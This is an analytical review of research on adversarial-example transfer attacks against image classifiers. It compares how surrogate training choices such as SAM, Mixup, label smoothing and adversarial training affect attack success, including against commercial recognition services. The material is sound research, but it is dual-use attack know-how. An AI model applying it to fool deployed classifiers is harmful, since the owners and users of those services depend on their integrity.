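Gubri and colleagues came to SAM while studying a different question, why stopping a surrogate's training early improves transfer. Attackers had long known about this effect, and a popular explanation was that networks learn robust features first and fragile ones later. Gubri and colleagues tested this with altered versions of CIFAR-10, one containing mostly robust features and the others mostly fragile ones. Stopping early improved transfer from surrogates trained on either kind of feature and to targets trained on either kind. If training simply moved from robust to fragile features, surrogates trained on fragile features should have kept improving with more training.

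Dividing the learning rate by ten after epoch 50 of a 150-epoch run on CIFAR-10 made transfer to each of ten targets peak between epochs 51 and 55. Moving the drop to another epoch moved the peak with it, and without a drop there was no peak. The largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian with respect to the weights, a measure of sharpness, fell steeply at the same time as transfer peaked. As training continued, sharpness slowly rose again and transfer declined. The timing suggests that flat minima help transfer, but lowering the learning rate also changes how well the network fits its data, so sharpness may not be the cause.

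SAM is a more direct test of the idea because it explicitly optimizes for flatness. Gubri and colleagues got the best results with $\rho=0.3$, six times the original value. The table shows the average attack success rate against ten target models with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Surrogate training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.1% | 17.8% |
| Standard, stopped early | 70.2% | 20.0% |
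| Slight adversarial training | 62.5% | 49.7% |
| SAM with $\rho=0.3$ | 85.5% | 48.8% |

SAM clearly beat slight adversarial training on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar shift in how SAM compared with the input penalties, so smoothing the loss around the input may matter more for larger images. Better accuracy doesn't explain why a large $\rho$ improves transfer. For an ImageNet ResNet-18, raising $\rho$ from its original value improved transfer but lowered SAM's accuracy from 70.3% to 67.9%. Regularizing the weights doesn't always help either, since stronger weight decay reduced transfer.

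SAM may also do more than smooth the loss around the image. The RAP attack searches for adversarial examples in flat regions of the input, which should make the surrogate's smoothness less important. But on ImageNet at 4/255, replacing the standard surrogate with the SAM one raised RAP's success rate from 26.2% to 56.2%. This 30-point gain was almost the same as the 31-point gain without RAP. Higher gradient similarity could be the additional effect, but Gubri and colleagues did not measure it.

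Their explanation is compatible with the two-factor account, because flat minima could make a surrogate smoother and better aligned. *LGV* proposes another way flat minima could help transfer. If the target's loss surface is a slightly shifted copy of the surrogate's, an adversarial example on a broad peak still has a high loss after the shift, while one on a narrow peak may not. *LGV* reports that flatter weights lead to adversarial examples on flatter peaks. This argument is about the loss surface where the attack ends, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured smoothness where it starts. A theorem in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) also combines two factors, flatness around the adversarial example and a measure of how far the surrogates differ from the target.

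Separating these explanations would require measuring weight sharpness, input smoothness and gradient similarity on the same set of surrogates. If weight sharpness still predicted transfer among surrogates with equal smoothness and similarity, the two factors would not fully explain transfer.

### Adjusting the weights during the attack

Some newer methods flatten the surrogate during the attack. Chen and colleagues' method begins each attack step with a SAM-like weight update, which lowers the surrogate's loss on both the clean image and the current adversarial one. The attack then follows gradients from the adjusted network, and restores the original weights once the image is finished. On ImageNet, its average success rate was higher than that of the best earlier attacks, by nearly 5% against convolutional targets and nearly 10% against transformers.

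This shows that an attacker can improve a surrogate without any training data, but it does little to explain why the surrogate improves. Teaching the network to label its current adversarial example correctly is a small amount of adversarial training, so the update mixes two tricks. The attack also averages gradients over points near the image, which smooths them in another way.

Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, tested a similar weight adjustment separately. Their attack also learns a good starting perturbation, and they ran it with and without the adjustment on networks that label every pixel of a street scene. The adjustment smoothed the surrogate's loss within about ten steps. They scored each target by how well its labelled regions overlapped the true ones, so a lower score means a stronger attack. With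 a convolutional surrogate, FCN, the adjustment slightly weakened the attack on a convolutional target, UPerNet, raising its score from 2.4 to 2.7, but strengthened the attack on a transformer, SETR, lowering its score from 40.1 to 38.4. The same pattern held for every target and with a second surrogate.

The changes are small, and the attacks on convolutional targets had little room to improve. Still, smoothing the surrogate did not help against every target. Springer and colleagues found a similar pattern with adversarial training, where transformer targets needed a larger training budget than convolutional ones. The two-factor account could explain this difference if the adjustment made the surrogate less similar to other convolutional networks but not to transformers. Liu and colleagues did not measure gradient similarity, so this is a guess.

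## When the target is trained differently

Nearly all the comparisons so far used targets with standard training. An outside attacker can't assume this, because many classifiers in use were trained on augmented images and some on adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained VGG16 targets on CIFAR-10 with Cutout, CutMix, Mixup, label smoothing or adversarial training, and attacked them from ResNet18 surrogates. Some of the results are hard to explain by model smoothness and gradient similarity.

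### The generalized hypothesis

The distribution-shift hypothesis originally covered only targets trained on the original data. The generalized version covers an attacker who doesn't know what the target learned from. Let $D$ be the original data, $D'$ an altered version and $D_t$ the target's own training data. The claim is that

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_t}\big[S(F_{D'},G_{D_t})-S(F_{D},G_{D_t})\big]<0$$

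generally holds. In words, a surrogate trained on the original data should align better, on average over the ways a target might be trained, than one trained on altered data.

Most of the training tricks lowered the surrogate's gradient similarity to the target. Averaged over six VGG16 targets, the similarity was 0.086 for a standard surrogate, 0.074 for Cutout, 0.051 for Mixup, 0.035 for CutMix and 0.033 for label smoothing. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.01 raised it to 0.091, but only because that surrogate aligned so well with the target trained the same way.

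Such averages depend on which targets the attacker expects to attack. A Mixup surrogate aligns far better than a standard surrogate with a Mixup target, but far worse with a standard target. If more than about 47% of targets used Mixup and the rest had standard training, the Mixup surrogate would align better on average.

The table compares a standard surrogate with one trained the same way as the target. Success rates are for untargeted attacks.

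| Training of the VGG16 target | Similarity, standard surrogate | Similarity, matching surrogate | Success, standard surrogate | Success, matching surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.141 | same | 71.4% | same |
| Cutout | 0.135 | 0.140 | 76.3% | 79.1% |
| CutMix | 0.056 | 0.064 | 79.5% | 54.6% |
| Mixup | 0.038 | 0.160 | 69.3% | 54.4% |
| Label smoothing | 0.014 | 0.022 | 72.3% | 46.7% |
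| Adversarial, budget 0.01 | 0.131 | 0.178 | 51.3% | 77.0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.05 | not reported | not reported | 22.5% | 69.6% |

The figure for the standard target comes from the main comparison at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues don't state the perturbation budget for the other targets, but it is almost certainly 8/255 too, because the success rates are similar. The surrogate trained with SAM and the Jacobian penalty succeeded in 75% to 84% of targeted attacks on the four augmented targets. Against the standard VGG16, it succeeded in 77.6% at 8/255, compared with 32.9% at 4/255 and 97.5% at 16/255. Zhang and colleagues also don't state how strong the augmentations were, so the similarities and the success rates may come from different strengths.

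Two CutMix networks have a gradient similarity of only 0.064, and two label-smoothed networks only 0.022, far below the 0.141 between two standard networks. The hypothesis was based on the intuition that networks trained on the same data should align, but for CutMix and label smoothing, sharing the same kind of altered data hardly helps alignment.

### A label-smoothed target with almost no similarity

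A standard surrogate is only a tenth as similar to the label-smoothed VGG16 as to the standard one, yet it fools the label-smoothed one slightly more often (72.3% against 71.4%). The surrogate's smoothness can't make up for the lost similarity, because the surrogate is the same in both cases. The result is probably not a fluke, since adversarial examples made on a standard network also fooled the heavily label-smoothed network that Fu and colleagues tested.

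The target's own gradient could explain this result only if the target were extraordinarily fragile. In the linear approximation that Demontis and colleagues used, a longer target gradient can compensate for lower similarity, but here it would have to compensate tenfold. With a similarity of 0.014, an attack at 8/255 moves the image along the target's gradient only about as far as a direct attack at 0.11/255 would. That small a change would have to fool the target 72% of the time.

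More likely, the cosine at the clean picture misses alignment that appears further along the attack. Zhang and colleagues estimate similarity on training pictures, which their CIFAR-10 networks fit almost perfectly, so the loss gradient there is tiny. In a standard network, this is largely because high confidence shrinks the gradient without changing its direction. Label smoothing also trains a network to keep a fixed gap between the correct class's raw score and the others, which may leave the scores nearly flat around each training picture. The small gradient that remains could point in almost any direction, even if the larger gradient farther from the picture points the same way as in other networks.

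A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose that moving by $(u, v)$ from the clean point raises the surrogate's loss by $u$ and the target's by $u^2+0.1v$. At the clean point, the target's gradient is $(0, 0.1)$, perpendicular to the surrogate's, so their cosine is 0. Halfway through an attack of length 1, at $(0.5, 0)$, the target's gradient is $(1, 0.1)$ and the cosine is 0.995. By the end, the attack has raised the target's loss by 1. If the two networks swap roles, the cosine at the clean point is still 0, but the attack moves only along $v$ and doesn't raise the other network's loss.

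The directions differ because the attack follows the surrogate's gradient and never uses the target's. An unrepresentative gradient at the clean picture sends the attack the wrong way if it belongs to the surrogate. If it belongs to the target, it lowers the measured similarity and may do nothing else. (The theorem counts the target's curvature only against the attacker, because it assumes the worst case. In this example the curvature is what makes the attack succeed.)

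Real networks show a similar asymmetry. A standard surrogate and a Mixup target have a gradient similarity of 0.038, and the attack succeeds 69.3% of the time. A Mixup surrogate and a standard target have a similarity of 0.035, but at 8/255 the attack succeeds only 27.6% to 49.1% of the time, depending on the strength of the Mixup. The surrogate trained with SAM and the Jacobian penalty fooled the Mixup target 94.5% of the time and the standard target 96.6%, so the Mixup target isn't simply easier to fool. The gap is wider with CutMix, where the attack succeeds 79.5% of the time in one direction and at most 37.6% in the other.

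So very low gradient similarity on clean images doesn't by itself prevent transfer. This weakens the earlier explanation of why Mixup and CutMix make poor surrogates. Their low similarity to standard targets may partly reflect gradients that no longer guide the attack well, which would weaken the attack against any target.

### Matching surrogates that do worse

The Mixup surrogate is more similar to the Mixup target (0.160) than two standard networks are to each other. Yet it fooled that target less often than the standard surrogate did (54.4% against 69.3%), and the gap was wider in targeted attacks (15.8% against 37.5%). The size and curvature of the target's gradient can't fully explain this difference, because both surrogates attacked the same target.

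The two-factor account can explain this, because Mixup mostly makes CIFAR-10 surrogates rougher. The AutoAttack results also suggested that PGD works less well on Mixup surrogates. The extra similarity probably helped somewhat, since adversarial examples from the Mixup surrogate fooled the Mixup target more often than the standard target.

Another possibility is that the gradients of two Mixup networks share a direction that is of little use to an attacker. A network that fits Mixup perfectly loses confidence steadily as a picture fades into any picture of another class. The gradients of all such networks therefore share a component that depends on the direction toward the average of the other pictures. But an attack at 8/255 covers at most about 9% of the typical distance between two CIFAR-10 pictures, which would lower the network's confidence only to about 91%. One could test this conjecture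 by removing that direction from both gradients and checking whether their cosine similarity stays high.

The label-smoothed surrogate is smoother than the standard one, so roughness can't explain its lower success rate. Its gradients are also slightly more similar to those of the label-smoothed target (0.022 against 0.014), so on both factors it should transfer better. Instead it succeeded 46.7% of the time, compared with 72.3% for the standard surrogate. The 0.008 difference in similarity is too small to rely on, but the greater smoothness should still have helped. This result conflicts with the account more directly than any other in these tests.

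If results against the standard VGG16 target are a guide, weak attacks on the surrogate explain only a little of that gap. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack at 8/255 raised the label-smoothed surrogates' success against that target by at most five points. A better explanation may be that the surrogate is flat around each training image. Curvature measured there would be low, so the surrogate would look smooth, but the attack would start by following a nearly arbitrary gradient.

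### Adversarially trained targets

Training the surrogate the same way as the target helps a great deal when the target is adversarially trained. At a training budget of 0.05, untargeted success rose from 22.5% with the standard surrogate to 69.6% with the matching one, and targeted success rose from 4.8% to 35.5%. At a budget of 0.01, untargeted success rose from 51.3% to 77.0%.

Similarity alone also doesn't explain the standard surrogate's low success. Its similarity to the target adversarially trained with a budget of 0.01 is 0.131, only slightly below its 0.141 with the standard target, but its success is 20 points lower. The target's own gradient is a plausible cause, because adversarial training shortens gradients and moves the decision boundary away from each picture, so the same perturbation has less effect.

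Adversarial training makes the matching surrogate smoother than the standard one, and its gradients are also more similar to this target's (0.178), so the account predicts the gain. The account also fits the result for the surrogate trained with the input-gradient penalty. That surrogate has nearly the same similarity to the target (0.174), but its attacks succeeded 91.2% of the time, 14 points more than the matching surrogate's. Greater smoothness is the likely explanation, since input penalties gave the smoothest surrogates of all the methods.

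Zhang and colleagues report that, for every kind of target, the best surrogate was one of their two SAM combinations, which did better even than a surrogate trained the same way as the target. For the target with a budget of 0.05, the best one must have been SAM with the input-gradient penalty, because SAM with the Jacobian penalty reached only 47.1%. A SAM combination is therefore a reasonable default for attackers who don't know how the target was trained, though which of the two is better depends on how robust the target is.

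### Lowering the target's learning rate

Lowering a target's learning rate can also make it harder to fool, with no change to its data, as Zimmer and Karame found on CIFAR-10 (see the section on input gradients). Their transfer attack used a SAM-like search for adversarial examples in flat regions of the loss. They also ran a query attack, which uses no surrogate and instead sends the target up to 500 altered versions of a picture, using the returned scores to choose the next one. The table gives results for a single ResNet18, with both attacks at 8/255.

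| Learning rate | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |

Almost all the protection appears at rates below 0.01, where clean accuracy starts to fall noticeably. The trade-off was much worse on ImageNet, where lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 11% to 20% but cut clean accuracy from 69% to 47%.

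A target's poor clean accuracy alone explains little of its resistance to transfer, although a badly trained target may have learned something different from the surrogates. Three other settings, a learning rate of 0.0002, a very high weight decay and a very high momentum, each gave a clean accuracy of 84%. Under the transfer attack, accuracy fell to 49% with the low learning rate, 8% with the high weight decay and 4% with the high momentum.

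The low-rate targets were harder to fool with adversarial examples made on other models, but the query attack worked better on them. A more distant decision boundary therefore doesn't explain the result either, which points to a difference in direction.

### From learning rate to transfer

Zimmer and Karame argue that a lower learning rate protects the target because it leads to sharper minima in the weights, which make the loss rougher around each picture. As the target gets rougher, they argue, its gradients also align less with the surrogates', and transfer falls.

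The step from learning rate to sharpness has a simple basis. Near a minimum with curvature $\lambda$, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the distance $t$ from the lowest point to

$$t_{\text{new}}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,t.$$

If the curvature $\lambda$ at a minimum exceeds $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, each step overshoots by more than the last, and training can't stay there. A learning rate of 0.1 rules out minima with a curvature above 20, whereas a rate of 0.0001 allows curvatures up to 20,000. Momentum raises this limit but keeps it inversely proportional to the learning rate. Zimmer and Karame cite Cohen and colleagues (2021), who found that the sharpness reached by full-batch training scales this way, and later work in which the relationship roughly holds for small batches.

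A high ceiling on sharpness allows training to end in a sharp minimum but does not force it to, and Zimmer and Karame did not measure the sharpness of their own networks' weights. Their schedule also lowers the learning rate toward zero in every run, so the ceiling rises by the end whatever the starting rate. But Gubri and colleagues saw sharpness fall steeply just after the learning rate dropped.

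Batch size offers another check, because Zimmer and Karame also cite evidence that sharpness depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size. If only this ratio mattered, raising the batch size from 128 to 2,048 would have the same effect as lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to about 0.006. Targets trained with learning rates of 0.004 and 0.008 kept an accuracy of 5% and 1% under the transfer attack, while the large-batch target kept 27%. The larger batch made the target more robust, as the ratio predicts, but the ratio doesn't account for most of the improvement.

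The step from weights to pictures has the weakest theoretical support. The inequality in the section on SAM shows that flat weights limit the curvature around a picture. Zimmer and Karame need the converse, that sharp weights make the loss rough around a picture, and this doesn't follow. For example, halving the first layer's weights in a simple two-layer ReLU network and doubling the second layer's leaves the output the same for every picture. The input curvature is therefore unchanged, but the curvature with respect to the first layer's weights becomes four times as large. Zhang and colleagues also found that flattening the weights had only a marginal effect on smoothness.

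Zimmer and Karame measured higher input curvature at lower learning rates, but some of that increase may come from lower confidence. The two-class formula in the section on label smoothing gives a network with 90% confidence an eigenvalue 90 times that of a network with 99.9% confidence, even if their score gradients are equally long.

The last step is to show that roughness and low similarity reduce transfer. In the upper bound that Zimmer and Karame use, only the drop in similarity to nearly zero supports their conclusion. But the label-smoothed VGG16 also had near-zero similarity, and this didn't protect it. Low similarity on clean images therefore isn't enough to explain the results for the low-rate targets.

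The two results are compatible if the label-smoothed target's gradients are misaligned with the surrogate's only near clean images, while the low-rate target's are misaligned throughout the attack. Researchers with access to the surrogate and both targets could check this by computing the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and each target's at every PGD step. The cosine should rise during the attack for the label-smoothed target and stay low for the low-rate one. They could also attack the low-rate target from a surrogate trained at the same low rate. Zimmer and Karame used only default surrogates, so an attacker who guesses the target's settings might do much better, as matching surrogates did against adversarially trained targets.

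## How well two numbers predict transfer across all the tricks

We can compare the tricks directly on one pair of networks, with ResNet18 surrogates attacking a standard VGG16 on CIFAR-10. In the table, "before" means Zhang and colleagues predicted whether transfer would rise or fall before testing it. "After" means the direction follows from the account once smoothness and gradient similarity are known. "Not at all" means the two factors pull in opposite directions, so the account doesn't predict a direction.

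| Training | Smoothness | Similarity | Success at 8/255 | When the account gave the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | baseline | 0.141 | 71.4% | – |
| Mixup | mostly worse | 0.035 | 27.6–49.1% | After |
| CutMix | mostly worse | 0.036 | 15.7–37.6% | After |
| Cutout | mostly worse | 0.103 | 53.1–71.9% | After |
| Label smoothing | better | 0.047 | 44.8–46.8% | Not at all |
| Adversarial, small budget | better | 0.139 | 82.7% | After |
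| Adversarial, large budget | better | lower | below its peak | Not at all |
| Input-gradient penalty | much better | 0.139 | 93.2% | After |
| Jacobian penalty | much better | 0.185 | 91.3% | After |
| Weight-gradient penalty | better | 0.153 | 87.1% | After |
| SAM | better | 0.196 | 94.1% | After |
| SAM + input-gradient penalty | better (expected) | 0.153 | 95.5% | Before |
| SAM + Jacobian penalty | better (expected) | 0.219 | 96.6% | Before |

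The ranges run between the weakest and strongest settings, and the similarity figures may come from other strengths than the success rates.

The account indicated whether transfer would rise or fall for ten of the twelve tricks, and it was right each time, except that the weakest Cutout setting left transfer unchanged. However, only two of the ten were real predictions, and the account was built to explain the rise in transfer under mild adversarial training.

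Gradient similarity alone would have predicted transfer almost as well as both numbers together. For nine of the tricks, similarity moved by at least 0.01 in a known direction, and transfer success moved the same way, again apart from weak Cutout. Smoothness alone would have made the wrong prediction for label smoothing. Adding smoothness helps mainly with mild adversarial training and the input-gradient penalty, where similarity hardly changed but success rose by 11 and 22 points.

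### The regressions

Zhang and colleagues also tested the account statistically. For each of the 24 combinations of eight targets and three perturbation budgets, they calculated how strongly each factor correlated with the transfer success rate, then fitted a regression on both factors.

A correlation coefficient, $r$, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. A regression on two factors looks for the constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ that bring

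$$a+b\times\text{smoothness}+c\times\text{similarity}$$

as close as possible to the measured success rates. Its $R^2$ is the share of the variance in those rates that the formula accounts for. With a single factor, $R^2$ is just $r^2$.

The two factors together explained 77–92% of the variance on CIFAR-10 and 69–85% on ImageNette. The table breaks this down for some of the targets.

| Dataset and target | Perturbation budget | Similarity alone | Smoothness alone | Both |
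|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 4/255 | 83% | 29% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 16/255 | 58% | 57% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 4/255 | 77% | 17% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 16/255 | 34% | 49% | 77% |
| ImageNette, VGG16 | 4/255 | 75% | 17% | 85% |
| ImageNette, VGG16 | 16/255 | 58% | 27% | 78% |
| ImageNette, DenseNet121 | 4/255 | 74% | 21% | 82% |
| ImageNette, DenseNet121 | 16/255 | 73% | 24% | 83% |

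The second factor adds much more in some settings than in others. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet50 at 4/255, similarity alone explains 83% of the variance and smoothness adds only 8 points. The best statistical case for having two factors is the DenseNet121 at 16/255, where each factor alone explains less than half of the variance but together they explain 77%.

Against the CIFAR-10 VGG16 at 8/255, success rates in the main comparison have a standard deviation of about 27 points. If success rates varied about as much among the surrogates in the regression, its $R^2$ of 0.906 leaves a typical error of $27\times\sqrt{1-0.906}$, or about 8 points. That is small enough to tell CutMix from SAM, but too large to rank SAM, the two input penalties and their combinations, which all lie within about 5 points of one another.

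Adding the surrogate's accuracy and the attack's success on the surrogate as predictors alongside smoothness and similarity raised $R^2$ by at most 5 points. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that smoothness and similarity dominate. But they had deliberately kept the surrogates accurate and the attack strong, so the two added quantities varied too little to explain much. The result therefore provides little evidence about inaccurate surrogates or weak attacks.

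By definition, a smaller eigenvalue means a smoother model, so if smoothness helps, the eigenvalue should correlate negatively with transfer success. But the published correlations for smoothness are all positive, from 0.41 to 0.77. Taken literally, they would mean that rougher surrogates transfer better, which contradicts the results for the input penalties. Zhang and colleagues must have reversed the sign before calculating the correlations, or used some other measure that grows as the eigenvalue shrinks, though they don't say so. Reversing the sign doesn't affect $R^2$.

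### No general trade-off

The published figures also reveal how the two factors relate to each other, which Zhang and colleagues do not report. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the correlations of similarity and smoothness with success, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two factors. Then

$$R^2=\frac{r_1^2+r_2^2-2\,r_1r_2\,\rho}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The only unknown in this equation is $\rho$. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet50 at 4/255, $r_1=0.912$, $r_2=0.540$ and $R^2=0.909$, which gives two solutions, $\rho\approx0.30$ and $\rho\approx0.78$. Neither factor depends on the attack's budget, so $\rho$ must be the same at all three budgets. Only the first solution meets this condition, with a value of about 0.30 at each budget. Across the eight targets, $\rho$ ranges from 0.09 to 0.42.

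So smoother surrogates tended to be slightly better aligned with the target. An overall trade-off between smoothness and similarity would make $\rho$ negative, so there was none across the tricks in this study. But $\rho$ depends on the mix of tricks, and a study with more label smoothing and heavy adversarial training could well get a negative value. Because the values of $\rho$ are low, the second factor mostly carries information that the first one lacks, which is why adding it can improve the prediction so much.

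### From similarity to smoothness as the budget grows

On CIFAR-10, as the perturbation budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255, the correlation between gradient similarity and transfer success fell for all four target models, while the correlation for smoothness rose. For the DenseNet121 target, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.59 for similarity and rose from 0.42 to 0.70 for smoothness.

The account predicts this shift because smoothness matters more the farther an attack moves from the clean image. Zhang and colleagues suggest that attackers might therefore want to balance smoothness and gradient similarity differently depending on the perturbation budget.

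A ceiling on success rates probably contributes too. Against the CIFAR-10 DenseNet121 at 16/255, ten of the sixteen settings in the main comparison succeeded more than 95% of the time. Greater gradient similarity can't raise those rates much further, so its correlation with success weakens. Whether a ceiling would also strengthen the correlation for smoothness is less clear. Repeating the regressions on log-odds, which have no upper limit, would show how much of the shift remains.

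The shift is much weaker on ImageNette. For the DenseNet121 there, the correlation for similarity barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.85, and the one for smoothness rose from 0.46 to 0.49. This is a problem for the explanation, because smoothness should matter more on ImageNette, where an attack can travel seven times as far. But the correlation between smoothness and success at 16/255 was lower on ImageNette (0.49–0.62) than on CIFAR-10 (0.70–0.77). Noisy measurement may be the cause, since smoothness varied widely between random seeds for the augmented ImageNette surrogates, and noise in a factor weakens its correlation with other variables. Or the eigenvalue at the clean picture may be less informative about the loss seven times farther away.

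### What a good fit leaves untested

Each regression has its own constants for one target at one budget, so a good fit means only that the two factors can rank surrogates against that target. A standard surrogate fooled the label-smoothed VGG16 despite a similarity near zero, which suggests that the same smoothness and similarity can produce different success rates against different targets.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted each formula to all their surrogates at once. They never left out a trick and predicted it from the others, which would be a much harder test. The single tricks and standard training come to 48 settings, but these cover only nine tricks and a baseline. Five strengths of Mixup, or three random seeds of one strength, are not independent pieces of evidence. A formula fitted to eight of the tricks might predict the ninth well, or it might fail badly on a trick like label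 smoothing, for which the two factors predict opposite effects on transfer.

The families of tricks also differ in more than smoothness and similarity. Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing all change the labels, have low similarity and transfer badly. If they share another property that hurts transfer, such as gradients that mislead PGD, similarity would look more important than it is.

A rough check is to leave out every surrogate trained on altered pictures or labels. That leaves seven kinds of surrogate in the first table: standard training, the three gradient penalties, SAM and its two combinations. The correlations below, between similarity and success against the VGG16, are calculated from the published averages.

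| Perturbation budget | All surrogates (Zhang and colleagues) | Seven trained on unaltered data |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 8/255 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| 16/255 | 0.82 | 0.42 |

At 4/255, similarity ranks these seven surrogates nearly as well as it ranks the full set. At larger budgets, much of its apparent predictive power comes from the large gap between the augmented surrogates and the rest. With only seven surrogates, the correlations are very uncertain, and most of these surrogates are close to the maximum transfer rate at 16/255. Still, an attacker who already avoids augmentation would learn less from similarity than the full-set figures suggest.

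Another weakness is that the formula adds the two factors, so enough smoothness can always make up for poor similarity. The flat, poorly aligned surrogate in the toy example shows why this is wrong. Smoothness should help more when similarity is higher. A regression that included the product of the two factors could test this and would be closer to the theory.

An outside attacker can't measure gradient similarity to an unknown target model, so the two numbers are more useful for explaining past attacks than for forecasting new ones.

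### The dispute over commercial services

Tests on commercial services come closer to an outside attacker's position, but two studies of them disagree. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked the image-recognition services of Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google with 180 combinations of surrogate, training data and attack. They used 200 starting pictures for each of two tasks. According to Zhang and colleagues, Mao's team found no strong correlation between transfer and either data augmentation or adversarial training.

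Zhang and colleagues responded by testing their own ImageNette surrogates on three of the four services, excluding Google's, with the earlier study's code. The table gives untargeted success rates.

| Surrogate training | Alibaba, 8/255 | Alibaba, 16/255 | Baidu, 8/255 | Baidu, 16/255 | Amazon, 8/255 | Amazon, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.6% | 52.2% | 30.0% | 53.8% | 9.4% | 13.4% |
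| Mixup | 12.4% | 33.8% | 20.4% | 39.6% | 8.6% | 10.8% |
| CutMix | 12.4% | 29.2% | 19.4% | 35.0% | 8.0% | 10.8% |
| Adversarial, budget 1 | 35.0% | 82.6% | 38.2% | 60.4% | 9.6% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, budget 5 | 15.6% | 60.0% | 22.2% | 53.4% | 7.8% | 16.0% |

Mixup and CutMix did worse than standard training in every column, and the smaller training budget did better. The differences are tiny on Amazon's service at 8/255. The larger training budget did worse than standard training on all three services at 8/255, but at 16/255 it did better on two and about the same on Baidu's. Under the smoothness and similarity account, one would expect this reversal from a very smooth but poorly aligned surrogate, though a robust surrogate that resists small attacks would also produce it.

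The published rates have no error bars, and they depend on how one defines success for a service that returns several labels. On Amazon's service at 8/255, the standard surrogate had a targeted success rate of 23.0%, more than twice its untargeted rate. That would be impossible with a single-label classifier, where every targeted success is also an untargeted one. The targeted rate is probably higher because adding a chosen wrong label to the list is easier than removing the right one.

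But the two studies tested different things:

- **Augmentation.** Mao and colleagues flipped, rotated and distorted the pictures and changed their colours, all with the original labels. None of this resembles Mixup or CutMix. The nearest equivalent is Cutout, which also keeps the label and did little harm on ImageNette.
- **Adversarial training.** They compared surrogates with and without it instead of varying the training budget. If transfer rises and then falls, a single strength can land anywhere on the curve, including where it matches standard training.
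- **How much of the surrogate changed.** For object recognition, they took pretrained networks and retrained only the last layer. The input gradient still passed through all the frozen layers, so neither trick had much chance to change it. Zhang and colleagues describe fine-tuning their pretrained networks without mentioning any such restriction.
- **Accuracy.** Their other object-recognition surrogates learned from scratch on roughly 4,000 pictures, and pretraining improved accuracy significantly. Surrogates that haven't learned the task well fall outside the account.
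- **The attack.** They used nine attacks, several of which look for the smallest change that fools the surrogate. Examples that barely cross the surrogate's decision boundary tend to transfer badly however the surrogate was trained.

Any of these could hide an effect that appears with strong tricks and a strong attack, so the findings are compatible. Mixup, CutMix and mild adversarial training change transfer to real services considerably, while ordinary flips and rotations may not. Running the earlier study's augmentations through the later study's procedure would show whether the choice of augmentation explains the difference.

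Mao and colleagues also report that simpler surrogates do not necessarily transfer better, whereas Demontis and colleagues had found that they do on average. This does not contradict the account, because Mao and colleagues defined complexity by the number of layers and parameters, and a shallow network can be rougher than a deep one. They used these counts because the variability of the loss took too much computation to measure for large networks.

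Their result on perturbation size may matter more. With the largest change to any pixel held fixed, examples whose perturbations had greater Euclidean length transferred better. Smoothness could improve transfer partly by making perturbations longer. On a smooth surrogate, the gradient's signs stay the same from step to step, so PGD pushes most pixel values to the limit. On a rough one, the signs flip, some values move back and forth, and the final perturbation is shorter. This is a conjecture, but it is easy to test by measuring the perturbations each surrogate produces. If smoother surrogates did better only because their perturbations were longer, their advantage should disappear among perturbations of equal length.

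### Evidence from other groups

The commercial tests can't measure gradient similarity because the services don't expose their gradients. To confirm the account independently, another group would have to train its own surrogates and measure smoothness, gradient similarity and transfer. Recent work mostly tests parts of the account.

The broadest comparison is by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, who reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and ran them under common settings on ImageNet images. They compared success rates but did not measure surrogate smoothness or gradient similarity. Some of their results are still relevant to whether those two properties explain transfer.

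Yang, Xiao and Yu confirmed that CutMix can help when a teacher network supplies the labels. The surrogate they trained this way fooled the twelve models other than ResNet50 an average of 56% of the time, compared with 33% for an ordinary ResNet50 under the same kind of attack. The best method for modifying the surrogate was to fine-tune it so that its gradients follow the distribution of the data. That fits the idea that gradient direction matters, but it is only suggestive without similarity measurements.

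Smoothing during the attack also worked well. The PGN attack, which penalizes the gradient's length to find flat regions of the loss, reached 68% on the same twelve models, compared with 33% for the basic momentum attack.

Targeting both factors at once was less successful. The common weakness attack uses several surrogates and combines a SAM-like search for flat regions with a term that encourages the surrogates' gradients to agree. Zhang and colleagues cite it as evidence that optimizing smoothness and similarity works. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, it fooled the nine models outside its set of surrogates 43% of the time on average, while a plain attack on the same surrogates together reached 52%. This shows that a method designed around both ideas can do worse than a simple one, but it isn't a direct test of the account, because the attack doesn't change how the surrogates are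 trained, and gradients that agree across surrogates may still differ from the target's.

Wang and colleagues note that the torchvision library now supplies ResNets trained with stronger augmentation, which makes them more robust, and recommend using these versions. This is sensible for targets, but the same networks could be worse surrogates if the augmentation resembles Mixup or CutMix. Studies may therefore disagree simply because they use different versions of "ResNet50".

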